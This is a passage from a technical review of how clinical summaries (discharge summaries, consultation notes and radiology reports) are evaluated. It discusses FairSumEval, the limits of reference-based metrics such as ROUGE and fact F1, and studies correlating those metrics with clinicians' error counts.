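The most detailed of these audits is FairSumEval, which Dua, Wolff and colleagues introduced in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* in November 2026. They used 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each admission, two models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, drafted a discharge summary from the notes staff had written during the stay. Both models are well behind today's best. The reference was the hospital doctor's own discharge summary.

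A third model split all the summaries into atomic facts and answered two yes-or-no questions about each one:

- Do the notes that the models received support this fact?
- Does the other summary contain it?

The third model checked each reference fact against the candidate summary and each candidate fact against the reference summary. It could answer yes only if the text stated or unambiguously paraphrased every meaningful detail, and it had to quote the relevant passage. The answers identify matches, omissions and additions, with separate counts for facts the notes support and facts they don't.

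Dua and colleagues also calculate an overlap score for each of these two groups. Let *R* be the number of reference facts in a group and *G* the number of candidate facts. *M*ᵣ is how many of the reference facts the candidate contains, and *M*₉ is how many of the candidate facts the reference contains. These two counts can differ, because one fact in one summary may correspond to two in the other, so the score uses their average:

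$$M = \frac{M_r + M_g}{2} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{M}{R + G - M}$$

They call the score Soft IoU-S for facts with support and Soft IoU-NS for facts without it. (IoU stands for intersection over union, the shared facts divided by all the facts in either text.)

Soft IoU-S still penalises supported additions, because they increase *G*. In the heart failure example, suppose the notes support all three reference facts. Candidate A, which stops early, scores 2/3 (0.67). Candidate B, which adds two true facts about the kidneys, scores 3/5 (0.60). Candidate C scores 1.00, because its invented pacemaker falls into the other group, where the overlap is 0. Ranking by Soft IoU-S alone would therefore put the fabricating candidate first and the most informative one last. The full map, which Dua and colleagues treat as the main output, avoids this.

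### How much of the added content had support

The table gives the map for both models, with counts pooled over the 200 admissions.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate facts with support, also in the reference | 3,240 | 2,731 |
| Candidate facts with support, not in the reference | 3,574 | 4,829 |
| Candidate facts without support, also in the reference | 946 | 635 |
| Candidate facts without support, not in the reference | 2,657 | 3,705 |
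| Reference facts with support, missing from the candidate | 4,210 | 3,601 |
| Reference facts without support, missing from the candidate | 26,705 | 26,571 |

Of Llama's 6,814 supported facts, 3,574 (52%) were additions, or about 18 per summary. For Med42, 4,829 of 7,560 (64%) were additions, or about 24 per summary. Supported facts made up 57% of each model's additions, so a metric that compares only the candidate and the reference would penalise supported content more often than unsupported content.

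The true share of defensible additions may be higher. The support test was strict, so the map groups inferred additions with fabrications as unsupported.

We don't know how many of the 3,574 supported additions a doctor would want. Dua and colleagues gave every fact equal weight, so a nurse's routine observation counted as much as a new diagnosis. Clinicians checked whether the labels were accurate but did not rate the additions for importance.

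Whether supported additions count as faults can affect which model a researcher prefers. In a separate exercise, a language model compared the Med42 and Llama summaries for each admission without knowing which system had written which. It judged that Med42 had fewer supported omissions in 98 admissions and Llama in 48, with the rest tied. It also judged that Llama had fewer supported additions in 159 admissions and Med42 in 21. Of the 135 admissions with a clear winner on both questions, 102 had a different winner on each. Asked about overall clinical quality, the language model preferred Med42 in 86 admissions and Llama in 77. A researcher who regards supported additions as a fault would choose Llama, while one who cares more about omissions would choose Med42.

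### The ceiling on a reference-based score

The notes supported only 18.8% of the facts in the references (6,301 of 33,522), compared with 65.4% of Llama's facts and 63.5% of Med42's. The references were also much longer, with about 168 facts each against 52 for Llama and 60 for Med42.

This limits the score of even an ideal summariser. Suppose a candidate included every supported reference fact and nothing else. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.188, so

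$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.188}{1 + 0.188} \approx 0.32$$

The two models were far below this ceiling. On the pooled counts, Llama has a fact precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.13. Med42's F1 is 0.15. Deleting all of Llama's supported additions would raise its F1 only from 0.130 to 0.138, because additions reduce F1 very little when it is already low. In this dataset, unsupported content in the reference notes lowers the score far more than the penalty on supported additions does.

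When scores are this low, guessing can also raise them. At an F1 of 0.13, adding facts raises the score if more than about 7% of them are new matches with the reference. The reference contained 26% of Llama's unsupported facts and 15% of Med42's, so including them probably raised both models' scores. Some of these matches will have been sound clinical inferences, but a lucky guess would have raised the score just as much.

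ROUGE and BLEU scores correlated more strongly with Soft IoU-NS than with Soft IoU-S. For Llama's summaries, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.10 for ROUGE-L, and 0.43 and 0.04 for BLEU-4. The gap was narrower for Med42's ROUGE-L scores (0.42 and 0.21) but in the same direction. Dua and colleagues found the same direction when they repeated the analysis with two more models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B. This is unsurprising because about four-fifths of the reference has no support in the notes, so most of the text available for matching is unsupported. A higher ROUGE-L score is therefore weak evidence that a model has found more of the supported facts that the doctor chose. BERTScore followed the same pattern for Llama, but for Med42 neither correlation was clearly stronger.

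### How far to trust the 18.8%

The figure depends on a model's judgements, which Dua and colleagues checked in two ways. Five clinicians, each reviewing a different admission, agreed with 19 of 20 support labels and 19 of 20 match labels. In a larger check, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with 90% of the "support" labels and 86% of the "no support" labels.

Most reference facts are labelled "no support", so a 14% error rate on that label would noticeably change the supported share. If Claude were right in every disagreement, and the error rates held for reference facts, the supported share would be about 28% and the ceiling on F1 about 0.44. Both figures are still low, but the 18.8% is less precise than it looks.

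The notes were also incomplete for 86 admissions. The models could read only about 5,650 tokens, so they received just the earliest notes, and the end of the stay was often missing. Support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted, so cutting the notes short did not cause the low support. However, these patients had the shortest records, which may be why so little of their discharge summaries could be traced to the notes.

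The evidence also left out structured laboratory results and medication orders. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the notes in MIMIC-III come only from intensive care. If a patient spent two days in intensive care and a week on an ordinary ward, the doctor's summary covers all nine days but the notes cover only two.

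*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of the same database, found more support for reference sentences in the notes. It used only the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital course, and linked each sentence to between one and five sentences from the notes. A sentence counted as supported if the notes contained all its medical entities (diagnoses, drugs, procedures, treatments and tests) and its BERTScore precision against the linked sentences was at least 0.75. By this test, 41% of about a million reference sentences were supported.

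The test can count a whole sentence as unsupported because of one missing detail. One reference sentence reported that staff removed a chest tube "without complications", and it failed because the notes recorded the removal but did not mention complications. The higher figure probably also reflects the choice of section, because a full discharge summary includes medications and follow-up plans that doctors may decide on only as the patient leaves.

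*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of 100 summaries that doctors wrote for patients. Two medical students compared each summary with the hospital-course section alone and marked 286 passages that the section contradicted or did not support. Only 15 of these were contradictions. Hegselmann and colleagues say that the unsupported passages usually should not be regarded as errors. A doctor may have taken the information from another document, or may have known it without writing it down.

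### Where the untraced content comes from

In *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022) traced where the content of discharge summaries came from. They split 24 summaries from five Japanese hospitals into 772 short segments, each containing one piece of medical information. They counted a segment as coming from the inpatient record if at least half its word pairs occurred there. An author and two medical professionals checked the remaining 408 segments by hand, so they could recognise information that had been reworded.

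61% of the segments came from the inpatient record, about 17% from earlier clinical records, and about 7% from referral letters. Only about 4% came from no document. These included plans for after discharge, the doctor's reasoning, and remarks such as "able to eat" that nobody had recorded during the stay.

These shares imply that, given only the inpatient record, a perfect summariser that added nothing would reach a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.76. Given earlier records and referral letters as well, it would reach a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92. Most of the content that seems unknowable in such a study is therefore in files that the researchers did not give the model.

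The sample was small, and the share of segments from outside the inpatient record ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another. But the contrast with MIMIC-III is large enough to suggest that the share of segments found to be supported depends heavily on which documents the researchers have. Judgements of added content depend on this too, because a fact from a referral letter will look like a fabrication if the model has the letter and the person checking its output does not.

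### What consultation notes leave out

The transcript of a consultation contains nearly everything the clinician and patient said, so missing documents are less of a problem for notes written after a consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit the reference notes in two public collections against their transcripts. PriMock57 contains mock British general-practice consultations between clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American ones. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools.

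All 98 notes had at least one discrepancy that the audit classed as material, meaning it could change how someone understood or managed the patient.

| | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies of any severity | 1,030 | 703 |
| Missing facts among them | 574 (56%) | 356 (51%) |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Material missing facts per note | 5.8 | 4.1 |

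The last row is the most relevant to additions. A model that reported every material fact in a PriMock57 consultation would include about six facts that the transcript supports but the reference note omits. If the reference held 20 facts and the candidate matched all of them, those six additions would reduce its fact F1 from 1.00 to 0.87.

The other discrepancies were errors, unsupported statements and cases where the note turned a tentative remark into a definite one. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded this as a firm diagnosis. A candidate summary that keeps the doubt may be penalised twice under strict matching, because its hedged statement counts as an addition and the missing firm diagnosis counts as an omission.

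The audit almost certainly overstates how much the notes should have contained. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a single model audited the notes to a strict standard, that PriMock57's notes are terse by design, and that a concise note can properly leave out things the patient said. They also wrote 30 consultations of their own and listed the facts a complete note of each should contain. A model compiling such lists from the transcripts alone recovered 646 of the 650 facts in the human lists it was compared with. But its lists averaged 42 facts against 24 in the human ones, which suggests that models count more facts as necessary for a complete note than people do.

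However, a further check found that 13 of the extra facts were important ones that the human authors had missed, mostly advice about when to seek help and relevant symptoms that the patient had denied. A reference-based metric is least justified in penalising these additions.

### Revising the reference

Almost every reference hospital-course summary has some unsupported content, so discarding the faulty ones is impractical, according to Adams's thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024). Adams and colleagues instead trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. They corrupted supported sentences by swapping in other medical entities, then taught the model to restore the originals using the notes.

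They tested the revised references as training data for a summariser that predates the current generation of LLMs. When it was trained on the original references, 37% of the medical entities in its output were unsupported, compared with 6% when it was trained on one version of the revised references. One clinician rated summaries of ten cases, and the average score for consistency with the source rose from 1.5 to 3.5 out of 5, but coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7. Hegselmann and colleagues found a similar benefit from editing 100 references by hand, which reduced unsupported or wrong statements by Llama 2 from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary.

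Neither experiment tested whether revised references make a better scoring key. The revisions can also introduce errors. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the doctor's original sentence says that a patient with a cough received two cough medicines, which is plausible, though the excerpt from the notes does not mention them. The model's revision removes the medicines and says she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she reached the ward. But the excerpt says that the emergency team had taken her off BiPAP. The revision still passed as supported because the word "BiPAP" appears in the notes.

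Removing unsupported content from a reference would raise the maximum possible recall, but it would also increase the penalty on supported additions. Based on the pooled FairSumEval counts, Llama's fact F1 would have been about 0.32 instead of 0.13 if the references had contained only their 6,301 supported facts. Its 3,574 supported additions would have reduced its F1 by about 0.07, compared with less than 0.01 with the original references.

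To reduce that penalty, a revision has to add what the clinician left out. Fox and colleagues had a model do this for the consultation notes, and it made an average of 19 edits per PriMock57 note and 16 per ACI-Bench note. After two rounds, 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check. With a reference repaired this way, a candidate gets credit for supported facts that the original reference lacked, but a candidate as concise as the clinician's own note would now lose marks for omitting them. A team that has listed every important fact in the transcript could instead check the candidate against that list, without rewriting the reference.

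### Using several writers

Another remedy is to collect summaries from several clinicians. Suppose each clinician independently has a 30% chance of mentioning a certain fact. At least one of four references will then contain it 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). For a fact that 5% of clinicians would mention, four references raise the chance only to 19%. Extra references therefore help most with facts on which clinicians are divided, and less with facts that most overlook, such as a warfarin prescription recorded only in an old letter. Clinicians who trained together may omit the same things, which would make the real gain smaller.

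The Pyramid method scores a summary against a weighted inventory of content units (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003, *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*). *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good. The method divides several human summaries into units and uses the number of writers who included each unit to estimate how much it matters, giving more weight to units that more of them included.

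Suppose four clinicians summarise the heart failure stay. All four mention the exacerbation and the furosemide, three mention that the patient went home stable, two mention the doubled creatinine and one mentions the repeat test. The weights are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 14. In the simplest version of the score, a candidate earns the weight of each unit it contains. Candidate A earns 8 points, B earns 14 and C earns 11. B now ranks first because its true additions earn points and C's invented pacemaker earns none.

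This depends on at least one of the four clinicians having written about the kidneys. If none had, the total would be 11, and B and C would both earn all of it. A fact's weight is the number of writers who included it, which is a reasonable guide to importance when the writers had time to read the whole record, but a poor one when they all missed the same thing. The method also needs several summaries of every case, and routine care normally produces one.

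### Weighting facts by their consequences

The alternative is to judge directly how much each fact matters to the patient's care. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) worked with physicians to define six levels of clinical significance for facts in Thai consultations. The top three levels cover facts that affect the diagnosis, facts that affect treatment, and facts that clinical standards require, such as allergies. The lower three cover details useful for follow-up, details for future reference, and irrelevant material.

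A model extracts the facts from the transcript and assigns the levels. The evaluation then measures recall for all the facts and for those in the top three levels alone. Precision is the share of statements in the note that the transcript supports, so adding a supported statement does not lower precision, even if the physician did not write it down.

On 50 test consultations, Kalavantavanich and colleagues compared a standard prompt for GPT-5.4 with one that made the model extract and rank the facts before writing the note. The second prompt produced notes with more of the important facts (recall of the top three levels rose from 64.0% to 71.2%) and a smaller share of unsupported statements (precision rose from 90.5% to 95.2%). But these notes overlapped less with the physicians' notes, and ROUGE-L fell from 0.34 to 0.30.

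Importance levels need written definitions. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of details without a rubric, the models' agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although these were different models grading different details. An independent clinician who applied the same rubric to 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and differed by one grade on the other three.

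Kalavantavanich and colleagues use the levels only for recall. Their precision score penalises inferred additions in the same way as fabrications, but does not penalise any statement the transcript supports, even the irrelevant material in their lowest level. A model could therefore pad its notes with irrelevant details from the transcript without lowering its score.

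## Correlation studies: metric scores against clinicians' error counts

If reference notes leave out so much, a metric that relies on them may misjudge which summaries are good. Correlation studies test for this by comparing the metric's scores with the number of errors clinicians find in each summary. Errors should fall as scores rise, so the correlation coefficient is near −1 for a good metric and near 0 for a useless one.

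How useful these studies are for judging additions depends on what the annotators compare the candidate summary with. If they check it against the source, they will not count a supported addition as an error, so the scores of a metric that penalises it will correlate less closely with their error counts. Annotators who check only against the reference may count the addition as an error, which makes the same metric look more accurate than it is.

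### Seven datasets and 21 metrics

Ben Abacha and colleagues ran a large correlation study on clinical notes. They tried more than 50 metrics and variants, kept 21, and compared them on seven datasets. They chose the 21 partly for their correlations on some of the same data, so the best results may be slightly inflated. All the generated texts they scored came from models that predate today's LLMs.

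| Dataset | Pairs | Words per candidate | Words per reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-Dialog (note sections from consultations) | 400 | 15 | 36 |
| MEDIQA-RRS (radiology impressions) | 182 | 18 | 28 |
| Consult-Facts (consultation notes) | 54 | 203 | 214 |
| Consult, history section | 3,397 | 333 | 336 |
| Consult, assessment section | 3,141 | 149 | 177 |
| Consult, examination section | 2,144 | 163 | 137 |
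| Consult, results section | 540 | 38 | 15 |

For the first three datasets, annotators counted facts. The counts gave the factual precision and recall defined earlier, plus two error rates:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{hallucinated facts}}{\text{candidate facts}} \qquad \text{omission rate} = \frac{\text{omitted facts}}{\text{reference facts}}$$

The candidate's fact count is the sum of its correct, incorrect and hallucinated facts. An incorrect fact is one the model copied wrongly, such as a misstated dose. For the four larger datasets, annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked where information was missing.

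This scheme has no obvious place for a true fact that the reference lacks, as in the heart failure example. Adding such a fact lowered ROUGE precision, but it left the human scores unchanged if annotators ignored it and raised factual precision if they counted it as correct. Either choice weakens the correlation between ROUGE precision and the human scores. The annotators rarely counted the same number of correct facts in a text (kappa was 0.12 on Consult-Facts and 0.07 on MEDIQA-RRS), although their counts were correlated.

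The three versions of ROUGE-1 gave very different results.

| ROUGE-1 version and human score | MTS-Dialog | MEDIQA-RRS | Consult-Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision with factual F1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall with factual F1 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| F1 with factual F1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Precision with hallucination rate | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.73 |
| Recall with hallucination rate | 0.02 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
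| F1 with hallucination rate | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| Recall with omission rate | −0.60 | −0.74 | −0.84 |

On MTS-Dialog, ROUGE-1 precision did not predict overall factual quality. Recall alone had a correlation of 0.53 with factual quality, and combining it with precision to make F1 lowered the correlation to 0.40, so the metric worked better without a penalty for added words.

Consult-Facts provides the strongest support for penalising added content. The precision versions of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L correlated more closely with hallucinations than any other metric, without using the transcript. In these notes, text that was missing from the reference was evidently often false. Using F1 instead of recall barely lowered overall agreement (from 0.79 to 0.78) and strengthened the correlation with hallucinations from −0.39 to −0.55. If a model fabricates a lot and the reference contains most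 of what is true, penalising additions is a simple way to catch fabrications.

### Why precision worked on one dataset and failed on another

Some simple algebra helps to interpret these coefficients. Let *u* be the share of a candidate that is fabricated, and *v* the share that fails to match the reference for any other reason. Precision is then 1 − *u* − *v*. If *u* and *v* vary independently from one candidate to the next, the correlation between precision and fabrication is

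$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{\text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(v)}}$$

Squaring the coefficient therefore gives the fraction of the variation in precision that comes from fabrication, which is about 53% for Consult-Facts, 15% for MEDIQA-RRS and 3% for MTS-Dialog. These figures are rough because the annotators counted facts while ROUGE counts words, and candidates with more fabrications may also have more true additions.

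A weak correlation shows that *v* varies a lot but not why, because supported additions, inferred additions, rewording, repetition and wrongly copied values all contribute to it. A strong correlation doesn't rule out an unfair penalty. If every candidate had the same share of supported additions and nothing else contributed to *v*, precision would track fabrication perfectly even though every score was too low.

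Length explains part of the difference between the datasets. MTS-Dialog candidates averaged 15 words and their references 36, so a candidate of average length could reach a recall of at most 0.42 against a reference of average length. The better candidates were mainly those that included more, and precision does not measure how much a candidate includes.

The references also differed. Ben Abacha and colleagues say that the Consult references began as drafts from summarisation models, which makes overlap with machine-written text more likely. They mention this as a source of bias in favour of ROUGE, but it also affects how additions are scored. Someone correcting a draft will delete the fabrications but may well leave in true statements they would not have written themselves. Those supported additions become part of the reference, so any content in a summary that doesn't match the reference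 is more likely to be false.

The figure of −0.73 also comes from only 54 notes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.57 to −0.84. On the four larger datasets from the same collection, the correlation between ROUGE-1 precision and hallucinations ranged from −0.18 to −0.45, though annotators measured hallucinations differently there. The weakest correlations were −0.18 for results and −0.19 for examinations. Candidates for the results section were more than twice as long as their references, so they contained a lot of added text, yet precision was a poor guide to which ones had more hallucinations.

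The four metrics that agreed best with the human scores, averaged over the datasets, were BERTScore recall, ROUGE-1 recall and two combinations of MIST, ROUGE-1 recall and a model-based metric. Three of the four include ROUGE-1 recall, which never penalises an addition. All four were poor at detecting hallucinations, with correlations of −0.15 to −0.20, against −0.35 for ROUGE-1 precision. MIST alone had a correlation of −0.02 with hallucinations, as one might expect, since its formula can reward extra concepts.

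*MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for correcting errors in clinical notes, cites these results as its reason for using ROUGE-1, BLEURT (a metric trained on human ratings) and BERTScore. But the results support the recall version of ROUGE-1 much more strongly than the precision version. On the earlier study's combined measure of agreement, recall averaged 0.48 and precision 0.22.

### Errors counted against the recording

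In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners (GPs) compared candidate notes with the consultation itself. They listened to the 57 mock consultations of PriMock57 and took their own notes. For each consultation, they then corrected five candidate notes and listed the errors in them. Four of these came from models based on BART, a neural network that predates current LLMs. The consulting doctor wrote the fifth, but the researchers did not tell the GPs this.

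The GPs marked a statement as incorrect if it contained a factual error compared with the recording, and listed an omission if the note lacked a medical fact it should have included. Under these rules, adding a fact that the recording supports never counts as an error. If the GP thinks the fact belongs in the note, including it also reduces the number of omissions.

| Average per note | Doctor's note | Model's note |
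|---|---|---|
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length in sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| Time to correct, in seconds | 96.5 | 136.4 |

The doctors' notes were better on every count, but the average one was still missing 3.9 facts. A model that included those facts would lose precision if that note were its reference. GPs disagreed about how much to record, however. Agreement between pairs on omission counts ranged from none (−0.02, where 1 is perfect) to 0.54. Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to style, since some GPs document everything and others only the most important facts.

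Longer notes had more incorrect statements, with a correlation of 0.52, so a metric has to exceed that figure to be more useful than a sentence count. ROUGE-L precision reached 0.61 when the researchers averaged its scores over three references and 0.75 when they took the best of the three. (They reversed signs so that a higher figure always means closer agreement.) ROUGE-L recall reached only 0.37 and 0.42. For omissions, recall did better, at 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 for precision.

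This is further evidence that precision can guard against fabrication, and here the annotators had used the source. But one of the three references was the candidate itself after a GP had corrected it, so precision against that text largely measures how much the GP deleted or replaced. A candidate is usually compared with the doctor's note alone, and for that comparison the researchers report correlations with correction time but not with error counts.

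| Metric | Doctor's note as reference | GP's own notes as reference | Corrected candidate as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Edit distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The number of sentences in a draft note had a correlation of 0.41 with the time needed to correct it. ROUGE-1 and BLEU were weaker predictors of correction time when the doctor's note was the reference.

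Every metric in the table had a much higher correlation when the corrected draft was the reference. Moramarco and colleagues conclude that the metrics depend heavily on surface wording, which a corrected draft mostly preserves. A corrected draft also keeps any supported additions that the GP accepted, so the metrics no longer penalise them. The experiment changed wording and content together, so it can't separate their effects. The GPs' own notes, which gave the lowest correlations, were lists of salient points and sometimes had more detail than a normal record.

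Edit distance, the simplest metric in the study, performed about as well as BERTScore or better. It counts the characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the candidate into the reference. In the heart failure example, candidate A is 23 edits from the reference, B is 50 and C is 58. The fabrication in C adds more edits than the kidney warning in B only because its words are longer. The researchers suggest that edit distance does well because their human measures also reflect the work of correcting a text. A GP spends time deleting an accurate but unwanted sentence, even though it doesn't count as an error.

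### When annotators reject an inference

To see why the GPs had found errors in doctors' notes, a senior clinician on the research team re-examined two of the notes. In one, three of the five GPs had marked statements as incorrect and two had marked nothing. The disputed statements included "DM", for diabetes mellitus, and a remark that the patient did not check their blood sugar at home. The senior clinician found no errors in the note and concluded that the consulting doctor had inferred details that the patient had not specifically stated. For instance, the patient had mentioned diabetes, and doctors write "DM" to distinguish the common disease from diabetes insipidus, which is rare and unrelated.

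Some of the GPs counted these inferred additions as errors. ROUGE precision also penalises them when the reference lacks them, so part of its correlation with the GPs' counts may come from both penalising clinically sound inferences. The GPs may have been right to count one disputed statement as an error, though. The note recorded that the patient couldn't remember their last diabetes check, but the patient had mentioned a blood test three weeks earlier.

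### Ratings of problem lists

To write a problem list, a model has to infer diagnoses that the notes may only suggest. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, gave GPT-3.5 the subjective and assessment sections of 186 hospital progress notes and asked for the leading diagnoses. The reference diagnoses came from the plan section, which the model did not see. Raters with medical training scored the lists for plausibility, specificity and omissions, so the human scores are ratings rather than simple error counts.

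None of the ten metrics agreed closely with the raters. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.11, and the best metric, a version of BERTScore trained on medical concepts, had 0.19. No metric was significantly better than ROUGE-L. ClinicalBLEURT, which Ben Abacha and colleagues had trained on graded notes, had the lowest correlation, −0.18, so it tended to give worse lists higher scores. On their own data, it had tracked hallucinations better than any other metric in three of the four note sections.

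Additions could partly explain the weak correlation. The raters considered 76% of the 768 diagnoses plausible, and a diagnosis could count as plausible without appearing in the reference. A plausible diagnosis missing from the reference would therefore help the human score and lower ROUGE-L. But abbreviations, differences in specificity and problems that only the plan revealed would also weaken the correlation. To isolate the effect of additions, the researchers would have had to remove the plausible extra diagnoses, score the lists again and see whether agreement improved.

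Results vary widely between tasks. Du and colleagues list correlations of about 0.40 between ROUGE-1 and quality ratings of PET scan impressions, but only 0.16 to 0.22 between ROUGE-L and readers' ratings in the study by Van Veen and colleagues. For PET impressions, a metric adapted to that type of report reached 0.57. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of psychotherapy notes, the reference-based metrics gave values too similar to help in judging quality. Therapists' notes were roughly 10% less complete than the LLM's in both the human and automatic evaluations. People rated the therapists' notes as more faithful, but the LLM's notes scored higher on faithfulness in the automatic evaluation.

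### False findings in radiology

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use error counts for radiology reports that a model writes directly from a scan. The scan is the source, but annotators often compare the candidate only with the radiologist's report. In ReXVal, the standard dataset for testing these metrics, six radiologists compared 50 reference reports with four candidates each. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ReXVal's six error categories, which include falsely predicting a finding and mentioning a comparison with an earlier scan when the reference does not.

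A nodule that is visible on the scan but missing from the reference would probably count as a false finding under this procedure. Penalising it would then raise the metric's correlation with the radiologists' counts. Li and colleagues instead object to the counts because the radiologists often disagreed. For clinically significant false findings, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.32 to 0.55, depending on how the researchers had selected the candidates. For insignificant ones, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.24.

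Newer metrics use the same standard. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces an LLM-based metric and tests it against the ReXVal counts. *RadMatch* (2026) extends the approach to CT scans of the body, with radiologists comparing 300 candidate reports with their references. GREEN, an LLM judge, counts errors in the ReXVal categories. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces GREEN's prompt, which instructs the model to count false findings but also to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. Taken literally, the second instruction would exempt every addition from the count.

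*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that metric scores fall as false findings increase, as they should if precision reliably guarded against fabrication. Radiologists counted errors in three machine-written candidates for each of 208 reports. The study then used Kendall's coefficient to measure how far metric scores and error counts agreed in ranking the candidates for the same report. A negative coefficient means that scores fall as errors increase. The strongest coefficient any metric reached was −0.51 for omitted findings but only −0.08 for false findings, which was not distinguishable from zero.

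Comparing candidates for the same case matters because difficult cases can produce both longer reports and more errors. In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes on ReXVal. When they compared candidates for the same X-ray, BLEU-4 ranked the one with fewer errors higher only 45% of the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to 71% when they mixed candidates from different X-rays, and error counts in the mixed data had a correlation of 0.55 with report length. The correlations from consultation notes also come from mixed data, so differences between consultations may partly explain why precision appeared to do well there. Ben Abacha and colleagues used rates instead of raw counts, but this removes only the simplest effect of length.

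Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists mark false findings in 100 machine-written reports by checking them against the images, so a true finding missing from the reference no longer counted as an error. The table gives the percentage of report pairs in which each metric gave the higher score to the report with fewer false findings.

| Metric | ReXVal, errors against the reference | Errors against the image, reader 1 | Errors against the image, reader 2 |
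|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| RadFact | 77 | 58 | 58 |
| GREEN | 71 | 52 | 59 |
| ROUGE-L | 46 | 45 | 66 |
| BLEU-4 | 42 | 47 | 63 |

RadFact, which uses an LLM to check each sentence against the reference, and GREEN both did much worse when the image was the standard, as expected if the ReXVal counts had favoured metrics that treat true additions as errors. But CRIMSON's performance hardly changed, and the two tests differed in other ways. ReXVal compared candidates for the same X-ray, which were real reports on other patients that researchers had picked for their high scores on particular metrics. The second test compared machine-written reports on different X-rays. The readers were also an uncertain standard, since one reader's counts predicted the other's ranking of false findings in 71% of pairs in one direction and 58% in the other.

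## Comparisons of rankings: when metrics and people order the models differently

Researchers often care less about the score of any one summary than about which of several models is best, so they average each model's scores over many summaries. A metric that tracks errors poorly on single summaries may still rank models well enough, because random scoring errors largely cancel out in an average, but scoring errors that always go in the same direction for one kind of model do not.

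Suppose each reference contains 20 facts. A model that has learned to imitate clinicians' summaries also writes 20 per summary, while a more thorough model writes 30.

| Average per summary | Imitator | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that match the reference | 14 | 16 |
| Supported additions | 3 | 13 |
| Unsupported additions | 3 | 1 |
| Fact F1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The thorough model omits less of the reference and fabricates less than the imitator, but its F1 is lower. If individual summary scores vary around each model's average with a standard deviation of 0.15, independently for the two models, the imitator scores higher for a randomly chosen patient about 61% of the time. Its average over 100 patients is higher more than 99% of the time, so a larger test set makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

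The penalty would do little harm if both models added the same amount of content. If the imitator made ten more supported additions per summary, its F1 would drop to 0.56 and the thorough model would come first. The penalty distorts the ranking only when models differ in how much they add, as they probably do when some were trained on clinicians' summaries and others follow a general instruction to summarise.

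A metric can also only recover the true order of two models if one exists. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, whether Llama or Med42 came out ahead depended on whether the judge looked at supported omissions or supported additions. Neither ranking of such a pair is wrong until researchers decide whether supported additions count for or against a model.

### Six systems that summarised medical reviews

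In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) studied summaries of medical research rather than patient records. The six systems, five entries and one baseline, came from MSLR, a 2022 contest in summarising the evidence for systematic reviews published by Cochrane. Each system summarised the abstracts of the studies a review cited, and the reference summary was the review's own conclusion. All six systems were trained on Cochrane reviews and predate today's LLMs.

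Wang and colleagues collected two kinds of human judgement. Annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared about 100 summaries from each system with their references. They recorded whether each summary agreed with its reference on the population, intervention and outcome (PIO), and judged fluency, the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim. Separately, five raters made 452 pairwise comparisons, choosing the summary that more accurately reflected the reference. The researchers combined the raters' rankings by giving each system a point for every system that a rater had placed below it.

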